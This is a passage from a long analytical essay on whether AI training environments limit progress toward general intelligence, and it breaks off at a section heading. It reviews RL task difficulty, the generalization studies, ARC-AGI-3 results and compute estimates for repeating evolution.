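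If all 64 attempts fail, every score equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all 64 succeed. In both cases, the scores don't change the weights, although the developer has paid for 64 attempts.

How often a task teaches something depends on how often the model succeeds at it:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 64 attempts include both a success and a failure |
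|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 2% | 73% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 47% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. With eight attempts, a task with a 2% success rate would produce both successes and failures just 15% of the time. Developers can make harder tasks usable by allowing more attempts, but each extra attempt costs money.

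The collection of tasks needs a smooth range of difficulty. One interviewee suggested a mixture in which the model succeeds at some tasks 30% of the time, at others 5%, and at others never. The model can learn from the easier tasks immediately, and the skill it builds may help it solve some of the tasks it used to fail every time. The developer might drop a task once the model succeeds at it about 70% of the time. A researcher added that the tasks should draw on shared skills.

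A graded series of purpose-built tasks is a man-made version of the favourable path in the hypothesis. Lenski and colleagues built one for their digital organisms. Even if environments with such paths rarely occur by chance, people may still be able to make them, and some now do so professionally. But the path develops only the abilities that its tasks require. A perfectly graded series of spreadsheet exercises, for example, may produce a superb spreadsheet user with no other skills.

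Software can also adjust the difficulty of tasks. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 programs, each of which generates endless problems of one kind, such as sorting a list, completing a Sudoku or finding a function with a given derivative. The model starts on the easiest problems, and whenever it gets about 90% right at its current top level, the program adds a harder level, with longer lists to sort, for example. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with Sudoku, so the problems can become harder than the people who wrote the programs could solve.

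Zeng and colleagues tried this on a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped gaining much after more than 20,000 hours of RL on powerful chips. Training on the 400 environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the old tasks raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute. The gain is modest, but for this model the choice of tasks mattered more than the amount of compute, a possibility Branwen had found hard to imagine.

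### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

A model's score can improve because it has learned to do something new or because it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these by allowing models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, for several families of models before and after RL. The problems covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

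The models that had undergone RL did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of math problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems that a model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

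Training can raise a model's success rate on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2% before training. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average first-attempt success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

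Lucky guesses could have raised the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. Of 25 hard problems in one set that an original model had got right at least once, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also found that the original models already assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that RL, as developers then practised it, did not produce fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, did extend the range of problems the learning model could solve.

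If Yue and colleagues are right, pretraining supplies the abilities and purpose-built tasks mostly select among them. That would support the view that developers are relying on a path to general intelligence that evolution and culture had already found.

On long tasks, though, it is harder to distinguish gaining a new ability from becoming more reliable at an old one. Suppose a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right a fifth of the time. It will complete the whole job about once in 10 million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the job 60% of the time. The original model would almost certainly have failed even with 256 attempts, so the pass@k measure would count the ability to do the job as new, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. Coherent work over long periods is part of what Ngo means by general intelligence,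 so this kind of reliability counts towards it. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that a model answers in one go, and they suggest repeated interaction with an environment as one possible way to get better results.

Cai and colleagues attribute the limit to the problems a model never solves. These are the problems that would extend its abilities, but every advantage on them is zero, so RL learns nothing from them. To get past this, they gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how soon the model succeeded. They then had the model study a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its ability, ran ordinary RL on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the process three times.

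On average, over five models and three sets of mathematical problems, the share solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points compared with the original models. With ordinary RL, it fell by 0.5 points. The original models had left 538 problems unsolved between them. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the originals had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

The stronger model's solutions complicate the comparison, because Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model extends a weaker model's abilities. A few solutions made a strikingly large difference, but the experiment does not show that rewards alone could have produced the improvement. Cai and colleagues also mention more favourable evidence, including *ProRL* (2025) by Liu, Diao and colleagues, which found that longer, carefully controlled RL could take models beyond their original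 limits.

Some of this disagreement may come from differences in the tasks. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University controlled every stage of training, so they knew what each model had already seen. RL raised the models' success rate within 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the tasks were difficult but not out of reach. So RL can take a model somewhat beyond what it learned in pretraining, provided the training tasks are slightly harder than those it can already solve. Without such tasks, RL mostly makes the model more reliable at what it can already do.

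### How far do the gains carry?

A model that solves new problems of the kind it trained on may still have only a narrow skill, so researchers have to test it on different kinds of problems to find out whether its ability is broader.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed the rules. In their card game, a model receives four cards and must combine their values to make 24. It trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then took a test in which they were worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, it trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The instructions stated the new rules each time. One version of the model learned by imitating correct solutions and the other by RL. These are their success rates, in per cent, under the changed rules (for navigation, the share of individual steps that were correct):

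| Test | At the start | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game in images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation in images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Training by imitation made the model worse at following new rules, and in the navigation task it almost destroyed that ability. RL improved it every time. But the new rules in the card game changed only the values of the court cards, and after RL the model still won only about one time in seven. RL also needed some imitation training first, to get the model to answer in a consistent format.

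Reinforcement learning (RL) may generalize better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) partly because of the examples that models imitate in SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the training data.

Transfer from mathematics to other subjects is a larger jump. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models that did well at mathematics and found that for most of them, the gains had not transferred to other fields. Gains transferred better in models trained by RL than in those trained by imitation. To check that the training method was responsible, they trained one 14-billion-parameter model both ways on the same mathematical problems.

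After RL, the model's score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming test and from 42.6% to 57.7% on a test of difficult science questions. Its average over four tests of reasoning outside mathematics rose from 30.2% to 51.0%. (The published table gives the average after RL as 60.0%, which does not match the four scores beside it.) Training the model to imitate solutions with long reasoning raised the average to 45.3% but lowered the programming score to 21.9%. Imitation also cut the score on a test of following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%, while RL left it about the same.

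Practice in mathematics improved other kinds of reasoning, which playing games had not done for AlphaGo. But more than half of the rise in the average came from one planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7% and both trained versions scored over 65%. Such a large gain from studying only mathematics suggests that the original model could already plan to some extent and was failing for a simpler reason, such as not working through the problem or not answering in the required form. Huan and colleagues also found that RL changed the model's internal workings and word choice less than imitation did. Some of RL's apparent transfer may therefore come from preserving the broad abilities the model gained in pretraining.

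The most direct test of the hard paths hypothesis trains a model in one world and moves it to another. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used five: an online shop, a search engine for answering questions, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a household described in text, and a grid in which an agent follows instructions. They trained a model in one world and tested it in all five. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the changes in score were as follows:

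| Trained in | Change there (points) | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Grid | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average the model gained about 41 points in the world where it trained and about 3 in each of the others. Training in one world sometimes lowered scores in another. After the model practised in the grid, its score in the online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

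Within a single world, the gains carried over very well. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The models therefore learned how a particular world works rather than simply memorising solutions, but most of that knowledge was useless in the next world, much as Ngo would have predicted. Xi and colleagues found more encouraging results when they trained a model in several worlds, either together or one after another. It could learn a new world without forgetting much about the earlier ones. That is useful to a developer who can build an environment for every job, but it does not amount to handling a job that has no environment.

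### Does it help to add more worlds?

Five worlds may be too few to make learning separate skills for each one wasteful, and broader ability might appear after training on hundreds or thousands. Programs that generate environments now make it possible to test this.

In an experiment from *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 programming problems of four kinds did better on mathematics tests, which were not part of the training, than one trained on 20,000 problems of a single kind. Since the number of problems was the same, the improvement must have come from variety. Zeng and colleagues held back 50 of their 400 environments for testing and found that models did better on these as the number of training environments grew.

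Adding more environments may bring diminishing returns. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models on 50, 75 or 85 generated environments, then tested them on unfamiliar software tools. Scores improved with each increase, but less from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75. *EnvFactory* suggests that the later environments overlapped more with earlier ones. However, the last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before, so we would expect a smaller gain even without any overlap.

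Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, generated a much larger set of 1,000 environments covering everyday situations, each run by ordinary code with a database behind it. A language model can also simulate an environment by making up the response to each action, but it may contradict itself. The database records each change, so a cancelled booking stays cancelled and the grader can check it. Agents trained only in these artificial environments performed strongly on three tests that had not shaped their training.

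The environments need not be realistic either. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) used simple rules, without a language model, to generate fictional worlds. Agents trained by searching short articles about invented people and places to answer questions that required several steps, such as finding the occupation of somebody's cousin's employer. This training made them better at searching for real information, and on newer tests they often did better than agents trained on real questions. The number of steps in a question mattered more for this transfer than other kinds of complexity.

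This is quite good news for anyone hoping to build an easy path cheaply. A program can write a question for almost nothing, whereas one designed by an expert costs hundreds of dollars. The agents also learned to search for longer on harder questions, roughly in proportion to the number of steps, without being told to. They must have learned a procedure, because there were no true facts to memorise.

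But it is a search procedure, and the researchers tested it on searching. Similarly, environments full of software tools made models better at using other software tools, and the 50 environments that Zeng and colleagues held out came from the same team and collection as the other 350. DeepMind's XLand agents also did well on new tasks, but these came from the same generator as their training tasks. These studies show that variety produces skills broader than any single task, which counts against the strongest form of the hard paths hypothesis, but they include few tests that are very unlike the training. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that performance still often collapses when an environment changes its rules, its available actions or what an agent can observe. It proposes a larger supply of different worlds as the remedy, which assumes that the collapse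 comes from too little variety.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, requires something closer to general intelligence. It consists of small interactive games that are new to the player and come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that the best AI model available when the test was released in March had scored 0.50%.

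That looked like strong support for the hard paths hypothesis until later models scored much higher. The earlier models had trained on enormous collections of tasks and could write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, yet they could barely play a simple game that nobody had explained to them. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% for Astra in September.

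Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. The scores differ because of the harness, the software through which a model plays. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The higher score comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the record of earlier moves and observations that the model can consult as it plays.

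Comparing 0.50% with 99.9% would therefore mix up progress in models with a change of software. On the standard harness, scores rose by about 62 percentage points from March to September, and changing Astra's harness added another 37. Astra's weights were the same on both harnesses, so most of its remaining failures on the standard one cannot have come simply from an inability to work out the rules. It more likely lost track of what it had already discovered.

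How much credit the model deserves for the higher score depends on what the features do. If they keep an organized record and would help equally with a tax return or a chemistry experiment, it is reasonable to count them as part of the system. If OpenAI had adapted them to games of this kind, its engineers would deserve some of the credit for the generality. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

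It is harder to determine whether developers trained their models for the format. The games used for scoring are not public, so they are difficult to memorise. A company could still generate thousands of similar games and train a model to explore them, which would be neither difficult nor expensive after the work on automatic environments. This would not be cheating, since people also get better at puzzles by doing puzzles, but it would change what the score means. The score alone cannot be used to determine whether a company did this.

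If OpenAI did train Astra on games it made itself, Astra may be like AdA on a larger scale, able to work out unfamiliar games as long as they are of a familiar kind. If it did not, training on other things taught a model to explore and understand worlds its developers had never prepared it for, and a 62-point improvement in six months would be very hard to reconcile with the idea that general ability is difficult to select for.

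## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

If purpose-built tasks turn out to teach only narrow skills, developers could try to repeat evolution on a computer. They could put simple artificial nervous systems in a virtual world, let the most successful ones reproduce with small changes, and repeat this until an intelligent one appeared. This would require no theory of intelligence, but it would take an enormous amount of computation. Several people have tried to estimate how much, mostly because the answer seems to set an upper limit, since no sensible way of building AI should take more computation than repeating evolution by brute force.

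Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as multiplying two decimals, and its rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The estimates are uncertain by factors of thousands or more, so the exponents matter far more than the digits in front of them.

### Counting worms

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates the computation done by all animal nervous systems, from the first neurons to modern humans. She calls this estimate the evolution anchor and calculates it by multiplying how long nervous systems have existed by their combined rate of computation.

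Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. At about 3 × 10^7 seconds per year, that is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

For the rate of computing, she starts with nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive today, and she takes 10^21. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses (the junctions between neurons), and she assumes that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. The rest is multiplication:

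10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s per worm = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would add 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes. Cotra treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode because there were no humans for almost all of evolutionary history.

She admits that she did not investigate these inputs thoroughly. She expects that engineers could improve on evolution, but she leaves the figure at 10^41, partly because it could be too low in other ways. For example, it omits whatever came before true neurons, and for animals with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

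### Counting insects

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012, based on insects. They asked how fast a computer would have to be to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year.

The estimate starts with 10^19 insects, each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. The figure per insect is deliberately generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals brings the total to 10^25. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year then requires running all these neurons 10^9 times faster than real time.

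The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail matters. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and one that reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour takes about 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments adds another three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Treating groups of neurons as units could instead take two or three orders off the simple model. So a neuron might cost anything from about 1 FLOP/s to about 10^10:

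low end: 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × 1 FLOP/s = 10^34 FLOP/s

high end: 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × 10^10 FLOP/s = 10^44 FLOP/s

The published range is 10^31 to 10^44. The high end agrees with the paper's inputs, but the low end is a thousand times too small. Reaching 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP/s, far less than any neuron model the paper mentions needs, so the low figure is probably a mistake.

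These are rates, whereas Cotra's figure is a total. A year at 10^34 FLOP/s comes to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, and a year at 10^44 comes to about 3 × 10^51. Cotra's 10^41 is slightly below the corrected low end.

The two calculations agree at that end partly by luck. In both, the world's nervous systems perform 10^25 FLOP/s, but Shulman and Bostrom reach that figure by assuming 1 FLOP/s per insect neuron. Cotra's figure for the human brain works out to about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, insects alone would perform 10^28 FLOP/s, and the anchor would rise to 10^44. That is too high, because human neurons have unusually many synapses and insects evolved after the first nervous systems. Still, the answer depends heavily on which animals one counts and how much computation one attributes to each neuron.

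Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a straightforward rerun of evolution would take far more computing power than was available. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which just reaches the published low end of 10^31 FLOP/s but is a thousand times less than the corrected low end.

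### What could an engineer save?

Natural selection is an inefficient way to search for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the race between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it has no way to use the effects of one mutation to predict those of a similar one. Where animals die young, better learners have little time to benefit. Cotra adds that populations were as large as their habitats could support, regardless of what size would be most efficient for a search. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can still be killed by lightning.

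In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (KatjaGrace, 2014), readers discussing Bostrom's later version of the estimate suggested further ways to reduce the computation. A program can take reproduction for granted and use an intelligence test to select which individuals have offspring. It can also kill off most of its individuals to help the search, which no natural population could survive.

Shulman and Bostrom thought such savings might amount to "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" and saw no good way to narrow this down. Starting from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, these would leave 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16. The last figure is hard to believe, because a processor that performs 10^12 FLOP/s would complete 10^16 FLOP in under three hours, and researchers have run much longer evolutionary searches without producing anything like a human mind. But a saving of 25 orders from the top of Shulman and Bostrom's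 range of estimates for the total computation would still leave about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The savings are hard to estimate partly because some of the apparent waste may have been useful. Suppose the next advance needs two mutations at once, which happens in one birth out of 10^12. A population with 10^15 births per generation would get the combination about 1,000 times each generation, so an engineer could shrink it to 10^12 births and save a factor of 1,000. Shrinking it further, to a million births, would save nothing more, because finding the combination once would then take about a million generations. If single mutations were enough, a population of a few thousand might have done just as well.

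How much computation an engineer can save depends on the shape of the fitness landscape. If the path is easy, the engineer can do without most of evolution's huge populations and long waits, but on a hard path evolution may have relied on them to get past the difficult places. For example, a much smaller population of digital organisms might have missed EQU, since only two individuals carried the damaged genotype that led to it.

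Existing AI systems seem to offer a more direct measure. Cotra notes that training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP, less than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in a second. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's draft review of criticisms of her figure, makes the same comparison with GPT-4, whose training took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about as much computation as a population of nematodes performs in two seconds. If computation on this scale were a good guide to ability, GPT-4 should be able to do roughly what those nematodes can do in that time.

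This is good evidence that engineers can produce some abilities with far less computation than evolution used, but we can't infer from it how much they would save if they had to start from nothing. AlphaStar is narrow, and GPT-4, though much broader, learned from text written by people. The 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP used to train it don't include the computation it took to produce those people.

A better test of intelligence would save the most computation. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a smooth progression of increasingly difficult intelligence tests, which would help the search avoid local optima. A reader in KatjaGrace's discussion wondered whether anyone could design such a series, and doubted that computation was the limiting factor. I think this doubt is justified, because a smooth series of tests that leads to general intelligence is an easy path, and anyone who includes this saving in an estimate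 has already assumed that someone can build one.

### The missing world

Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between the computation evolution used and the computation people would need to simulate something like it. Real animals evolved in surroundings that already existed, whereas a simulation has to calculate the ground its animals walk on, the food they look for and the other animals they meet.

Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that Cotra's estimate counts only the computation done by neurons. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so repeating evolution would also require simulating the animal's surroundings. Similarly, training AlphaGo required simulating a Go board as well as running the network.

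He was unsure how much computation this would add. Minecraft runs on a computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while a £1.2 billion supercomputer for weather and climate would reach 6 × 10^16. Both are negligible beside the 10^25 FLOP/s that Cotra allows for neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would add only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP to her estimate of 10^41. But that hardware serves only one player. Giving each of the 10^21 worms its own copy would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP/s, or about 5 × 10^48 FLOP over the billion years.

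Cotra left out the computation needed to run the environment because she expected the learner to use most of the total. Presenting text to a model takes almost no computation. In video games, the agent and the game used roughly similar amounts, and a larger agent could still have improved in the same game. She therefore saw no reason for the computation used by environments to grow faster than that used by the agents in them. This is reasonable for the systems developers train now, but less convincing for a rerun of evolution, in which a vast number of very simple creatures have to share a world much more complicated than they are.

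One commenter on Sempere's post argued that simulating a good environment would hardly change the existing estimate. If neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, the environment could take another 4 × 10^24. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre would get nearly 10^10 FLOP/s. A plot ten metres by ten would get almost 10^12, about what a powerful graphics card provides. That seems enough for quite detailed physics, and a designer could also use a smaller planet or use less computation for places where nothing lives.

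However, two million worms would have to share each square metre, leaving about 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's surroundings. The commenter acknowledged this and calculated that giving each worm the computing power of a modest graphics card would increase the computation required by about seven orders of magnitude, but doubted that the worms mattered much.

This answer causes a problem for the anchor, because nearly all of its 10^41 FLOP comes from worms. If worms contributed little to the evolution of intelligence, most of that computation was irrelevant and the anchor is too high. If they mattered, their surroundings probably mattered too, and the anchor may be far too low.

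Sempere also reports a way to judge the size of the error, from a conversation with Misha Yagudin. If the environment added 10% to the computation required, it would make no difference at this level of precision. Multiplying the computation by ten would mean Cotra had made a mistake, and multiplying it by 10^10 would be a disaster for the estimate.

Jennifer Lin, another critic whose arguments Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, added that a rerun would need a simulated environment, bodies that connect the simulated brains to it, and a range of possible brain designs at least as wide as the one evolution explored. She thought virtual reality was good enough that the environment would not be a technical obstacle, though running it could take a large share of the computation.

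Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would look much like nature. They expect that an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better and require less computation. They also consider using robots in the real world, but important evolutionary developments might take millions of years in real time. The artificial world they prefer again depends on people knowing how to design an environment that selects for general intelligence. A skeptic who thinks the details of nature were essential will expect repeating evolution to take much more computation.

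### How much energy was there?

Life runs mostly on sunlight, so another approach is to ask how much computing the available energy could have paid for. Ahuja and Schmidt start from a calculation by Ege Erdil, which uses Landauer's principle. This law of physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum energy per erasure is about 3 × 10^−23 joules. Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough for 10^47 erasures. Erdil then subtracts two or three orders of magnitude because a FLOP needs many erasures, and four or five because real systems use far more than the minimum energy. He subtracts another two or three because most of the energy did nothing for evolution, and two because Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees, not 3. That leaves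 around 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human being. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The whole body uses about 100 watts, which gives 10^13 FLOP per joule. They argue that the average joule of sunlight powered less computation than a joule of human food, and calculate upper limits of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10^40 using the body. Their best guesses are much lower, about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37.

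A different method gives ceilings reassuringly close to Cotra's figure, but they are less firm than they look because they depend mainly on a guess about how much energy went into computing, not on the laws of physics. A billion years of sunlight, converted at the brain's efficiency, comes to about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Getting from there to 6 × 10^40 requires assuming that only about one joule in three million went into computing. That may be about right, since most sunlight never reaches an animal, let alone a neuron.

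Even a firm limit on energy would cap only what living things computed. Simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an estimate by a blogger called Meandering moose, who wanted to simulate life molecule by molecule:

10^10 people × 10^28 atoms each × 10^6 for everything else × 10^16 seconds × 1 FLOP per atom per second = 10^60 FLOP

The factor of a million for other life and its surroundings is a guess, and the assumption of ten billion people is too high for most of the last billion years. But one FLOP per atom per second is much too low, because atoms exert forces on one another that a simulation has to keep recalculating. The figure is best read as a warning that simulating every detail would take an enormous amount of computation.

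| Estimate | What it covers | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, body | Sunlight at the body's efficiency, with deductions | At most 2 × 10^40 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain | Sunlight at the brain's efficiency, with deductions | At most 6 × 10^40 |
| Cotra | Nervous systems, mostly worms | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | Nervous systems, mostly insects | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
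| Erdil | Sunlight at the theoretical minimum, with deductions | 10^45 |
| Meandering moose | Every molecule | 10^60 |

### What if most runs fail?

All of these estimates describe a single history, in which evolution produced general intelligence. Selection effects prevent us from telling how lucky that outcome was, so a developer who repeated the process couldn't assume it would work again.

Let C be the cost of one full run and p the share of runs that produce general intelligence. If the runs are independent, a developer needs 1/p of them on average:

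expected cost = C ÷ p

If each run takes C = 10^41 FLOP and succeeds with probability p = 0.1, the expected total is 10^42 FLOP. If p is 10^−6, it is 10^47 FLOP. A developer who wanted a 90% chance of success would have to plan for more runs than the average, 22 in the first case and about 2.3 million in the second.

The evolution anchor is therefore an upper bound only if p is close to 1. Cotra thinks there is about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But she assumes that developers have "the requisite data and environments". Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, so one could accept her 90% and still expect most runs in most worlds to fail.

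The expected amount of computation can also be misleading, since nobody knows p. If p is equally likely to be 1 or 10^−6, the average is about 5 × 10^46 FLOP, even though there is a 50% chance that a single run is enough. The average is so large only because it would take about a million runs on average if p is 10^−6. If p is zero because general intelligence has no advantage in the chosen world, no number of runs will help.

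Starting again is not always the cheapest response to failure. In the hard-steps model, the chance of completing n unlikely steps grows roughly as the nth power of the time available. A developer could then extend one run instead:

extra time needed ≈ (1 ÷ p)^(1/n)

When p is 10^−6 and there is one hard step, the run has to be a million times as long, which saves no computation. With two hard steps, it only has to be a thousand times as long, which requires 10^44 FLOP instead of 10^47. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil used similar reasoning to conclude that correcting for luck would add at most about six orders of magnitude to the anchor. He also argued that no correction is needed if everything relevant to general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years, because hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. This argument holds only if the model is right and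 the earlier nervous systems were not unusual.

Extra time helps only if the population needs a lucky event to progress. A population stuck at a local peak could stay there for another billion years, so it would be better to start again, preferably in a different world. An engineer who could recognise a stuck population early could end the run, which would bring the computation needed below C ÷ p. But it isn't obvious what signs to look for, since an observer watching the worms of 560 million years ago would have had little reason to expect that evolution would produce animals capable of mathematics.

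The developer would also have to choose between a simple world and a more realistic one. Even if a molecular copy of Earth were certain to succeed at 10^60 FLOP, simple worlds at 10^41 FLOP each would take less computation on average to produce a success, as long as more than one in 10^19 attempts worked. So the developer would almost certainly choose simplified worlds, and p would depend on how well people had simplified them.

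### How far away is that?

In 2025 the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers often don't publish these figures, and newer models may have used more. The evolution anchor is about 2 × 10^14 times that estimate.

If the largest training run grew fivefold every year, it would close that gap in about 20 years:

| Share of runs that succeed | Expected FLOP | Multiple of the 2025 run | Years of fivefold growth |
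|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10^42 | 2 × 10^15 | 22 |
| 10^−6 | 10^47 | 2 × 10^20 | 29 |

Making success a million times less likely adds only nine years because the last column assumes that computation keeps growing exponentially. That is a reason to distrust the column, which is a calculation and not a forecast. Growth at this rate has to stop long before the times listed there unless computers become enormously more efficient. At the brain's 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, 10^41 FLOP would need 2 × 10^27 joules, as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in 500 years.

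Money would run out sooner. In a 2014 discussion hosted by KatjaGrace, Paul Christiano guessed that a program able to repeat evolution would be worth about $500 billion. He estimated that this would buy around 10^20 FLOP/s for a year, or 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Computing has become cheaper since, but $500 billion still buys far less than 10^41 FLOP.

A literal rerun of evolution is therefore infeasible for now, and any practical version depends on how much computation engineers can save. If they could save ten orders of magnitude and every run succeeded, they would need 10^31 FLOP, about 20,000 times the largest training run of 2025. If the same savings produced a world in which only one run in a million succeeded, they would need 10^37 FLOP, about 20 billion times that training run.

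## How should the hypothesis change a forecast?

A developer with 10^41 FLOP of computation but no environment that rewards general intelligence would still get only a narrow system. A forecast of when enough computation will be affordable therefore covers only one obstacle, and general AI could arrive well after that date.

### The forecasts of 2020

Ngo wrote *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* partly because AGI forecasters focused on computing power and algorithms. He gave no date, but his argument was a reason to expect AGI later, and one reader said it was making them rethink their estimates. Shah already considered hard paths a central reason for his relatively late forecasts, until GPT-3 led him to move them earlier.

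Cotra's report on biological anchors, from the same year, is a detailed example of a forecast based on computing power. It estimates the chance of transformative AI by comparing two quantities:

chance by year Y ≈ probability that (computation required ≤ computation affordable in year Y)

She used six estimates for the first quantity, including the evolution anchor. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, she gave that anchor a weight of 10%. She gave 65% to three estimates based on training a network about as powerful as a human brain, 10% to one based on the size of the human genome, and 5% to one based on the computation a brain performs before age 32. She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

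For the second quantity, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. Together, these trends make a given result about 2.5 times as affordable each year. Until one of them reaches its limit, a tenfold increase in the computation required therefore delays the forecast by about two and a half years.

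Her model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

As a separate caveat, the report recommended lowering these probabilities "by some amount" in case datasets and environments were not ready when the computation was. Cotra told Filan in 2021 that such considerations added considerable uncertainty, but probably less than the model already contained, since its estimates of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that even this understates the uncertainty, because she entered single guesses for several other quantities.

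### How the environment affects the computation required

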